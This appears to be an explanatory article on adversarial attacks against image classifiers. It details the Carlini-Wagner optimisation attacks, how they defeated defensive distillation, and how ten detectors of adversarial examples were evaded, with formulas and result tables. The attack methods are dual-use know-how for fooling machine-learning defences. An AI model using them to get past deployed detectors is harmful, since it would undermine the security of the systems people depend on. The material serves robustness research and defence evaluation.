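With confidence κ, the attack has to turn a lead of 1 into a deficit of κ, so the distance becomes (1 + κ)/5. Setting κ = 1 doubles the distance from 0.2 to 0.4 and the smallest workable c from 0.08 to 0.16. A distance measured with a positive κ therefore overstates the distance to the nearest error.

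The same geometry shows how a flat gradient hinders the search. If the model has a lead of 14 with a gradient of (30, 40), the nearest error is at distance 0.28. The margin loss reaches it once c is 0.0112. If the penalty is instead the negative of the correct class's cross-entropy, the search stalls close to the original image until c is about 350. At that value, the penalty's push at the boundary is about 16,000 times stronger than the distance term's pull, so the image overshoots the boundary.

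A fixed-budget L∞ attack on the first model moves both pixels by ε and removes 7ε from the lead. It succeeds once ε reaches 1/7, or about 0.143, so the model withstands the attack with a budget of 0.14 but fails with 0.15. An image's closest adversarial example depends on the norm. In the L2 norm, it changes one pixel by 0.16, so it lies outside both budgets.

### The search in practice

The optimiser also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The simplest way is to clip the image after every step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but it projects only onto the valid pixel range, with no perturbation budget. Clipping can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the image from where the earlier steps left it. Another option is to clip only inside f and leave the underlying variable free, but the variable can then drift far outside the range, where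 its gradient is zero and the optimiser can't bring it back.

The attack instead replaces δ with a new variable w, one entry per pixel value:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 (mid-grey) and w = 2 gives 0.98. This change of variables lets any optimiser run unmodified, but it didn't find closer adversarial examples than clipping after every step. In the tests with f₆ and random targets, the mean distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after every step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

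Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally close examples, but Adam found them much faster. In 92 percent of cases, it came within 5 percent of its best result in the first 1,000 steps.

The attack chooses c with a modified binary search for the smallest value that still produces the target label. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but left the adversarial example further from the original image than necessary. In 70 percent of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5 percent of the best distance for any c, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also start from several random points that are no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

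All this makes the attack slow. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, suggests fixing c to save time. But if the fixed c is too small, the attack fails, as the worked example shows.

Pixel values in stored images are whole numbers, but the attack ignores this during the search and rounds at the end. Rounding can undo very small changes, such as raising a stored pixel by 0.0015, which is less than half a level. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until it does. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed, and their success rates count only images that still fool the network after rounding. Most earlier work ignored rounding, which matters little when an attack changes pixels by 10 percent of their range.

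### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient to follow. The L0 attack works by elimination:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change, which at first means all of them.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, to estimate how much the change helped.
3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
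4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack returns (0.12, 0.16). The first pixel removes 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 of the lead and the second removes 0.64, so the attack freezes the first. Raising the second pixel by 0.25 still removes the whole lead. Freezing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the L0 distance is 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler rule of freezing the pixel with the smallest change led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Each round starts from the previous solution to save time. The final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible, since the attack never unfreezes a pixel.

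The L∞ norm causes a different difficulty. It depends only on the largest change, so its gradient pushes that one pixel down and ignores another that is almost as large. At the next step the two may swap places, and the search can oscillate between them without making progress. The L∞ attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (δᵢ − τ)⁺

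The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again, stopping when it can't find one. In the example, τ falls to 0.150 after 18 reductions, and a solution still exists. The next value, 0.135, is below the true minimum of 0.143, so the search ends there. Both attacks start with a very small c and double it until they succeed.

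### Comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared each version with the best earlier attacks for its norm. For L0, they used the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which starts with no changed pixels and greedily chooses two more to change at each step. For L2, they used DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool would solve the two-pixel example in one step, but it can't target a chosen label, so the comparison uses the easiest target. For L∞, they used FGSM and its iterated form, searching for the smallest ε at which each succeeded. The table gives mean distances, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100 percent.

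| Norm and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, random | CW | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, random | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 58 | (0%) |
| L2, easiest | CW | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, easiest | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞, random | CW | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, random | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞, random | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

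The CW attacks never failed. Their advantage was largest in the L0 and L2 norms, where the older attacks needed 1.6 to 2.8 times as much distortion on MNIST and 4.5 to 5 times as much on CIFAR-10. JSMA scores zero on ImageNet because it couldn't run there, since searching all pairs of pixel values would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

In the L∞ norm, the CW attack improved only slightly on iterated FGSM. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for CW, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. On ImageNet the distances were tiny for both attacks. In one case, the CW attack changed a label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

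The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterated FGSM. The L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised JSMA. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact timings because only some of the programs ran in parallel, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for attacking or testing a model, but far too slow for adversarial training.

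### The two meanings of "CW"

In many later papers, "CW" refers to PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. This attack takes a set number of steps within a fixed ε, without the constant c or a term that penalizes the size of the perturbation. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) describes its "C&W∞" attack this way and credits the practice to the code of two earlier projects. *MemLoss* (2025) uses the clearer name "PGD with CW loss".

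*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) lists a "CW-20" test beside "PGD-20". Both tests take 20 steps of 2/255 within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The results are accuracies, in percent, for one network design on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. PAT, the method the paper proposes, aims more for robustness to random changes than to the worst-case change.

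| Training method | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 45.80 | 44.94 |
| TRADES | 48.78 | 45.91 |
| MART | 51.30 | 47.02 |
| PAT | 32.53 | 30.51 |

Changing the loss is useful by itself. MART leads ordinary PGD training by 5.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 2.1 under CW-20, so most of its apparent advantage disappears. Across many models trained for L∞ robustness, Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left an average accuracy of 54.84 percent using cross-entropy and 50.42 percent using the margin loss. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* suggests that the difference may arise because a network trained on many examples from one loss learns to resist those in particular. As the training budget grew, its networks did better against PGD and worse against the margin-loss attack. The margin loss isn't always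 stronger, though, and was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on the 2017 CIFAR-10 model.

Some researchers still use CW in the original sense. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests classifiers that compare an image with stored examples, with and without a training penalty meant to stop small input changes from growing inside the network. Its CW attack runs nine search steps over c with 1,000 optimisation steps each. That makes 9,000 optimisation steps per image, compared with 20 for its PGD test on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the penalty raised the mean L2 distance between original and adversarial images from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.194 with or without the penalty, even though the penalised classifier was the most robust of the six models tested there under PGD.

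Such results needn't conflict, because an L2 distance can't be converted into accuracy under an L∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the nearest misclassified image is at an L2 distance of 0.194, the largest change to any one value could be from 0.0035, if the change is spread evenly, to 0.194, if only one value changes. The common L∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is within that range, so the L2 distance alone doesn't determine whether that image is within the budget.

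Even within one norm, measuring a distance for each image gives more information than measuring accuracy at one ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use these distances to plot robust accuracy against budget. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of correctly classified images whose measured distance is greater than ε, and a fixed-budget test gives one point on that curve. Suppose every image in model A has its nearest error at 0.5, while in model B half the images have it at 0.1 and half at 0.9. At ε = 0.3, A scores 100 percent and B scores 50. At ε = 0.6, A scores 0 and B still scores 50. Both models have a mean distance of 0.5, so the difference would not show in the average either. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

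Scionis and colleagues find minimum distances using a pool of seven newer attacks that doesn't include the CW attack. Each runs for at most 500 steps. Several adjust the allowed distance during a single run, shrinking it after a success and enlarging it after a failure, so they don't have to repeat the whole search for each value of c.

The double meaning of "CW" also affects how much a second test result adds to the first. When a paper reports accuracy under both "PGD" and "CW", the two results often come from the same search run with different losses, so gradient masking can make both attacks fail. The original attack can fail in the same way, but it searches without a fixed budget and can reveal errors just outside the budget chosen for the evaluation.

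## Defensive distillation: a defence that only disabled the attacks

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks while studying defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that this defence cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. It reduced accuracy only slightly and required no adversarial examples during training. Carlini and Wagner broke it twice within a year.

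### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks: a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns to each class. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. It also adds a temperature T to the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

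1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 60 percent "7" and 40 percent "1" instead of the ordinary label "7". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to make the network less overconfident and its output smoother, so that small changes to an image would have small effects. They also argued that, for fixed logits, raising T always shrinks the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the image. The finished network runs at T = 1, but they believed training had built the lower sensitivity into the weights. They acknowledged that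 this part of the argument needed more analysis.

They tested the defence with JSMA, the greedy attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They made 900 attempts per network, one for each of the nine wrong classes on each of 100 images, and the attack could change at most 112 pixels. With T = 100, its success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 points. The average share of pixels the attack had to change in an MNIST image rose from 1.55 to about 14 percent. But 112 pixels is 14.3 percent of an MNIST image, so the second figure may mostly reflect that limit.

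Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks might do better, but wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing about it. Papernot and McDaniel then tested FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03 percent to less than 1.5 percent.

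### Why the earlier attacks failed

Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a probability close to 1. At T = 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large.

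Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 5 logits in an ordinary network. The rival's probability is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. A network trained at T = 100 learns a lead of about 500, which is divided by 100 during training to give 5. In use, without that division, the rival's probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records zero. The gradient of the correct class's cross-entropy is proportional to the rival's probability, so it also becomes zero, and an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged.

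The table repeats this calculation for other temperatures, alongside the JSMA success rates that Papernot and colleagues measured.

| Training temperature | Lead in use | Rival's probability | Success on MNIST (%) | Success on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 5 | 0.0067 | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 25 | 10⁻¹¹ | 24.67 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 10⁻²² | 6.78 | 47.56 |
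| 20 | 100 | 10⁻⁴³ | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 500 | 10⁻²¹⁷ (stored as 0) | 0.45 | 5.11 |

At T = 1, where the second network still learns from soft labels, the defence did almost nothing. The protection came with the temperature.

The original paper already contained a warning sign. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother. But dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the distilled network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100. Step 4 therefore flattens the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. A higher T also doesn't always mean a smaller gradient when the logits are this large. If the top logit leads a rival by 500, raising the rival's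 logit by 1 changes its probability by about 0.00007 at T = 100, and by almost nothing at T = 1.

The vanishing gradient stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and Papernot and colleagues' version of JSMA, which uses gradients of the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner could make L-BFGS work again by using an objective based on logits. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also work, since this restores the e⁻⁵ from the example.

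The original version of JSMA, which used the logits, also failed on distilled networks, although its gradients don't vanish. It searches for pairs of pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others, giving every logit equal weight. It may therefore reject a change that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same change raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even if that class has almost no chance of being predicted either way. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change how the attack ranks pixel pairs, so the logits of a distilled network must also differ from ordinary ones in some way other than scale.

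FGSM's failure is harder to explain. FGSM fails at first because the gradient is zero, but Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remains effective against it even after the logits are divided by T. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM report for this, although that report doesn't mention dividing the logits, and they write that they don't know why distillation still works.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested distillation at T = 50 on MNIST and two similar datasets. On two of the three, FGSM usually returned the images unchanged because the gradient had vanished. Targeted FGSM restored the gradient, and the distilled networks were then as vulnerable as the others. This is consistent with how cross-entropy behaves, since it is steep for a very unlikely class where it is flat for the correct one.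 Overall, distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse. Ross and Doshi-Velez didn't report a test with divided logits, so the result that puzzled Carlini and Wagner remains unexplained.

### The two breaks

The first successful attack came in July 2016 and needed only small changes to JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T and computed gradients from the resulting probabilities. They also replaced JSMA's score for pairs of pixels with a simpler one for single pixels. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

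At T = 100, this attack produced the chosen label on 96.4 percent of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at all other temperatures from 1 to 100. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86 percent of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, the attack shows that an attacker who knows about the defence can exploit that knowledge by dividing by T. They advised anyone who sees an attack fail against a new defence to find out why.

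The CW attacks don't even need to know T, because their objective is the difference between two logits and never passes through the softmax. They succeeded on every image at T = 100 in all three norms. These are the mean distances for random targets:

| Norm | Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
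| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value", reporting that their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse against it and their L∞ attack did about equally well. This fits the MNIST results but understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. However, those distances might have grown only because the CW attack searched less well on the distilled network.

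Results from an attack that uses no gradients suggest that part of the increase was real. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran their Boundary Attack on networks distilled with Carlini and Wagner's code. Taking the square root of their squared distances gives a median L2 distance about 8 percent larger with distillation on MNIST and 52 percent larger on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore probably moved adversarial examples somewhat further away on CIFAR-10, but this is far from the near-immunity originally claimed. The mean L∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, still within the common budget of 8/255.

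Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 CW attack barely changed, with a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and distance. A higher temperature made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust. Carlini and Wagner reported this test only for MNIST, so it does not show whether temperature caused the larger distances on CIFAR-10.

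### The transfer test

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on one distilled at T = 100. The success rate reached 100 percent only at a confidence κ of 40, compared with about 20 for transfer between two ordinary networks.

The distilled network was harder to fool with transferred examples, but they still succeeded. Carlini and Wagner reported only success rates for this test, not distances, so it is difficult to judge how much harder. They recommended transfer tests for every new defence, alongside a strong direct attack, because transfer works even when a defence blocks gradients completely. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, though, because examples built on another model may miss errors that a direct attack would find.

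Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues defeated their own defence in a similar way in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained a substitute network on the distilled network's outputs, then ran FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images fooled distilled networks trained at T = 5, 10 and 100, although FGSM failed when run on those networks directly. Papernot and colleagues suggested that distillation reduces the gradients near the training images, while the substitute keeps the gradients that FGSM needs. The paper introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences of this kind.

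### The revised defence and what became of the idea

By early 2017 the defence's inventors agreed with this diagnosis. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, wrote that defensive distillation "accidentally" performs a kind of gradient masking. They said the same of adversarial training, which at the time usually relied on single-step attacks such as FGSM.

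A few months later, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade the original defence, and proposed a new version. It keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the original defence's large logits. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with dropout, which switches off some neurons at random, and the spread of its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" class. Each of its training labels divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the first network was less certain. This is meant to make the second network reject unfamiliar images instead of mislabelling them. An added term in the training loss is meant to help against very small changes to an image.

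Papernot and McDaniel tested this version only on MNIST and described the evaluation as preliminary. Its clean accuracy was 97.28 percent, compared with 98.41 percent for an undefended network. It correctly classified or rejected many FGSM and JSMA images with an L2 change below 4. An attack modelled on CW could still evade it when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Transferred examples did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the new version masked gradients less than the old one. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions the revision only as a fix for numerical instabilities.

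Some recent papers still recommend or use the original defence. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that researchers no longer consider it reliable by itself, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends combining it with other defences. But *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) calls the fall in attack success from 95 to 0.5 percent a "remarkable improvement" and attributes it to smaller gradients. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025), which compares optimisation methods, still distils its test network at T = 100 to make it more robust.

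The underlying effect has also reappeared without distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ordinary networks at various temperatures and tested them at T = 1. They reported greater robustness to PGD as a surprising benefit of high temperatures. These are their accuracies for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for both attacks:

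| Training temperature | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At T = 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one point, while CW caused the network to misclassify more than half of the images. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 37.32 percent. It is probably lower, because this CW test was weak. On the ordinary network, CW left accuracy at 19 percent, while PGD reduced it to zero.

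The sudden jump between T = 10 and T = 30 also points to rounding. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. With the lead of 5 from the earlier example, the rival's probability would be about 10⁻²² at T = 10, which 32-bit arithmetic can store, and 10⁻⁶⁵ at T = 30, which it can't. Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, but for a network trained at T = 100 it shrinks them. They could have checked for this by dividing the logits by the training temperature, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2016, but they don't report doing so.

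## Ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how each was evaded

A detector is meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples, so that the classifier doesn't have to label them correctly. Detection looked easier than correct classification, and many researchers worked on it in 2016 and 2017. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded all ten. Three of the detectors use a second classifier, three use principal components, two compare distributions, and two rely on randomness or blurring.

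### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The unaware attacker doesn't know there is a detector and runs the CW attack on the classifier alone. Any useful detector should catch the resulting examples. The informed attacker knows every parameter of the detector and tries to fool it and the classifier together. The partly informed attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but has neither the trained detector nor its training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy and relies on the resulting examples to fool the original too.

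The transfer test is worth running only if the unaware attack fails and the informed attack succeeds. If the unaware attack works, the partly informed attacker can use it, and if the informed attack fails, an attacker who knows less should fail too.

All the attacks were designed to produce a chosen wrong label while keeping the L2 distance from the original input small. The main measure was the mean of this distance, which was 2.05 on MNIST without a detector.

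### One function for the classifier and the detector

An informed attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once: the classifier must choose the target label, and the detector must accept the image. Carlini and Wagner turned these into one condition by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. For a classifier with N classes, they defined

G(x)ᵢ = zᵢ for each ordinary class i, and

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (d + 1) · M for the extra class, with n = N.

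Here M is the classifier's largest logit, and d is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image. If d is positive, (d + 1) · M is larger than M, so G outputs the extra class. If d is negative, G outputs the same label as the classifier. An image for which G outputs the target label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and the CW attack can run on G as if it were an ordinary classifier.

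Suppose the logits are 6 for the correct class, 4 for the target and 1 for a third class, with d = 0.5. The extra class scores 1.5 × 6 = 9, so the margin loss is 9 − 4 = 5. The search might reach an image with logits of 5 for the correct class and 7 for the target, and d = 0.2. This image fools the classifier, but the extra class scores 8.4, so the loss is still 1.4. Once d falls to −0.1, the extra class scores 6.3, so the target has the highest score and the loss is zero.

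The function works only if M is positive. With M = −2 and d = 0.5, the extra class would score −3, which is lower than M, so G would classify a flagged image as if the detector had accepted it. Carlini and Wagner don't mention this condition, but an attacker can meet it by adding a large constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

As in the original attack, they used logits to keep G roughly linear, so that a single constant c can work throughout the search.

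### Second classifiers

Grosse and colleagues added an extra class for adversarial examples to a classifier with N classes. They generated adversarial examples for an ordinary network, labelled them as class N + 1, and trained a new network on these and the normal images. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones.

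The detectors of Grosse and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. After Carlini and Wagner trained them on CW examples, they detected 98.5 and 98 percent of new CW examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of them. The informed attacker succeeded every time, though the mean distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26 (10 percent) against the Grosse detector and to 2.31 (13 percent) against the Gong detector. On CIFAR-10, even with an unaware attacker, the detectors had to reject 40 percent of clean images to catch 70 percent of adversarial ones.

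The transfer attack on the method of Grosse and colleagues succeeded 98 percent of the time at a mean distance of 5.3. Most of the increase over 2.26 comes from transfer itself, since the same test between two undefended networks also succeeded 98 percent of the time, at a distance of 5.1.

Metzen and colleagues' detector reads the activations inside the classifier instead of the image. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99 percent of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the unaware CW attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent but also rejected 28 percent of clean images. The informed attack on G defeated it completely. The mean distance from the original images rose by 34 percent, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still couldn't tell the altered images from the originals.

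In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues had already described a "dynamic adversary" that follows the gradients of the classifier and the detector together, and proposed training the detector on examples generated this way. Carlini and Wagner write that they trained Metzen's detector in the same way as Gong and colleagues' detector, on a fixed set of examples, so their result does not seem to cover the version trained against the dynamic adversary.

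### Principal components and the border of MNIST images

Principal component analysis (PCA) represents an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, in decreasing order of how much the training images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found the same on MNIST and looked for the cause.

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels along the border are almost always zero. Because these pixels hardly vary across the training images, the last principal components consist mostly of them. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. A typical attack changes pixels everywhere, including the border, where even a tiny change stands out. On CIFAR-10, where images fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and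 adversarial images. An attacker who knows about the detector can also evade it on MNIST by leaving the last components unchanged.

The table covers this detector and four others. A dash means Carlini and Wagner reported no result, usually because the detector had already failed.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on late image components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Caught on MNIST, missed on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by changing early components only |
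| Classifying from the first few components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | – | Succeeds at a shorter distance than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of hidden layers (Li and Li) | First stage catches 62% at 37% false positives on MNIST, 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, a test on sets of images (Grosse and colleagues) | Missed in sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
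| Averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels (Li and Li) | 80% of low-confidence examples lose their wrong label | Succeeds with no increase in distance |

The choice of baseline matters when judging Bhagoji and colleagues' method. Keeping only the first 25 components made their simple network almost three times as hard to fool as keeping all 784, but an undefended convolutional network was still harder to fool and more accurate. The hidden-layer detector is a chain of classifiers that rejects an image if any one of them does, so false positives accumulate, and the full chain would reject 92 percent of clean MNIST images. Blurring failed because averaging neighbouring pixels amounts to adding a convolutional layer, which the CW attack can differentiate through like any other.

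### Kernel density estimation

Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors, and these were the hardest to evade. The first measures how close an image lies to training images with the same predicted label, using the outputs h of the network's last hidden layer:

KDE(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over training images s with that label

The detector rejects images with a low score. Carlini and Wagner's formula is missing a minus sign, so as printed, it would give the highest scores to the images furthest from the training data.

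On MNIST, the detector caught adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80 percent of adversarial examples scored higher than the images they came from.

For the informed attack on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the CW objective:

max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half of the training set. The logarithm helps because KDE shrinks exponentially with squared distance, which would otherwise leave no good value of c. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusts it until the detector accepts it, so each phase can use its own c.

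This worked, but it raised the mean distance from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. Secrecy did not help the defender, since an attacker with 5 percent of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded at the same distance.

### Dropout

Feinman and colleagues' second detector runs the classifier many times, with dropout switching off different neurons on each run. A clean image should get nearly the same probabilities every time, while an adversarial one might not. The score is the variance of the probabilities:

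U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

where p is the vector of class probabilities from one run. Two runs that give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03) have a variance of 0.0002. Runs that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a variance of 0.32. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and rejected images above 0.02 on MNIST. The unaware CW attack was caught 75 percent of the time on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10.

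Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack replaced d in the function G with U minus the threshold, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the examples. They traced the failure to the loss. Because U depends on probabilities, it varies by orders of magnitude, so no single value of c works.

They then dropped U altogether. The new attack draws several fixed sets of switched-off neurons, each of which gives an ordinary network, and sums the margin losses over these networks. An image that gets the target label from all of them will probably get it from a fresh draw too, so its variance will be low. Averaging over random draws is an early case of what researchers later called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, at a mean distance of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10.

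Carlini and Wagner call dropout's 3.68 the largest distance that any of the ten detectors required, although kernel density estimation required 3.81. Dropout still held up best overall because it also worked on CIFAR-10, where it made the required distance about five times as large. They considered it the only detector not completely broken. They argue that the attacker never knows which neurons the next run will switch off, so the example has to fool networks the attacker hasn't seen, which makes the attack about as hard as a transfer attack. Even so, the altered CIFAR-10 images looked the same as the originals to people.

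### False positives and datasets

Many of the original papers reported a detector's accuracy, which combines missed attacks and rejected clean images into one number. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60 percent accuracy is very useful if it never rejects a clean image, but useless if it catches attacks by rejecting almost everything. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 percent or, better, a curve covering all thresholds.

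False positives matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial. A detector with an 81 percent detection rate and a 28 percent false-positive rate would catch 81 attacks and reject about 28,000 clean images.

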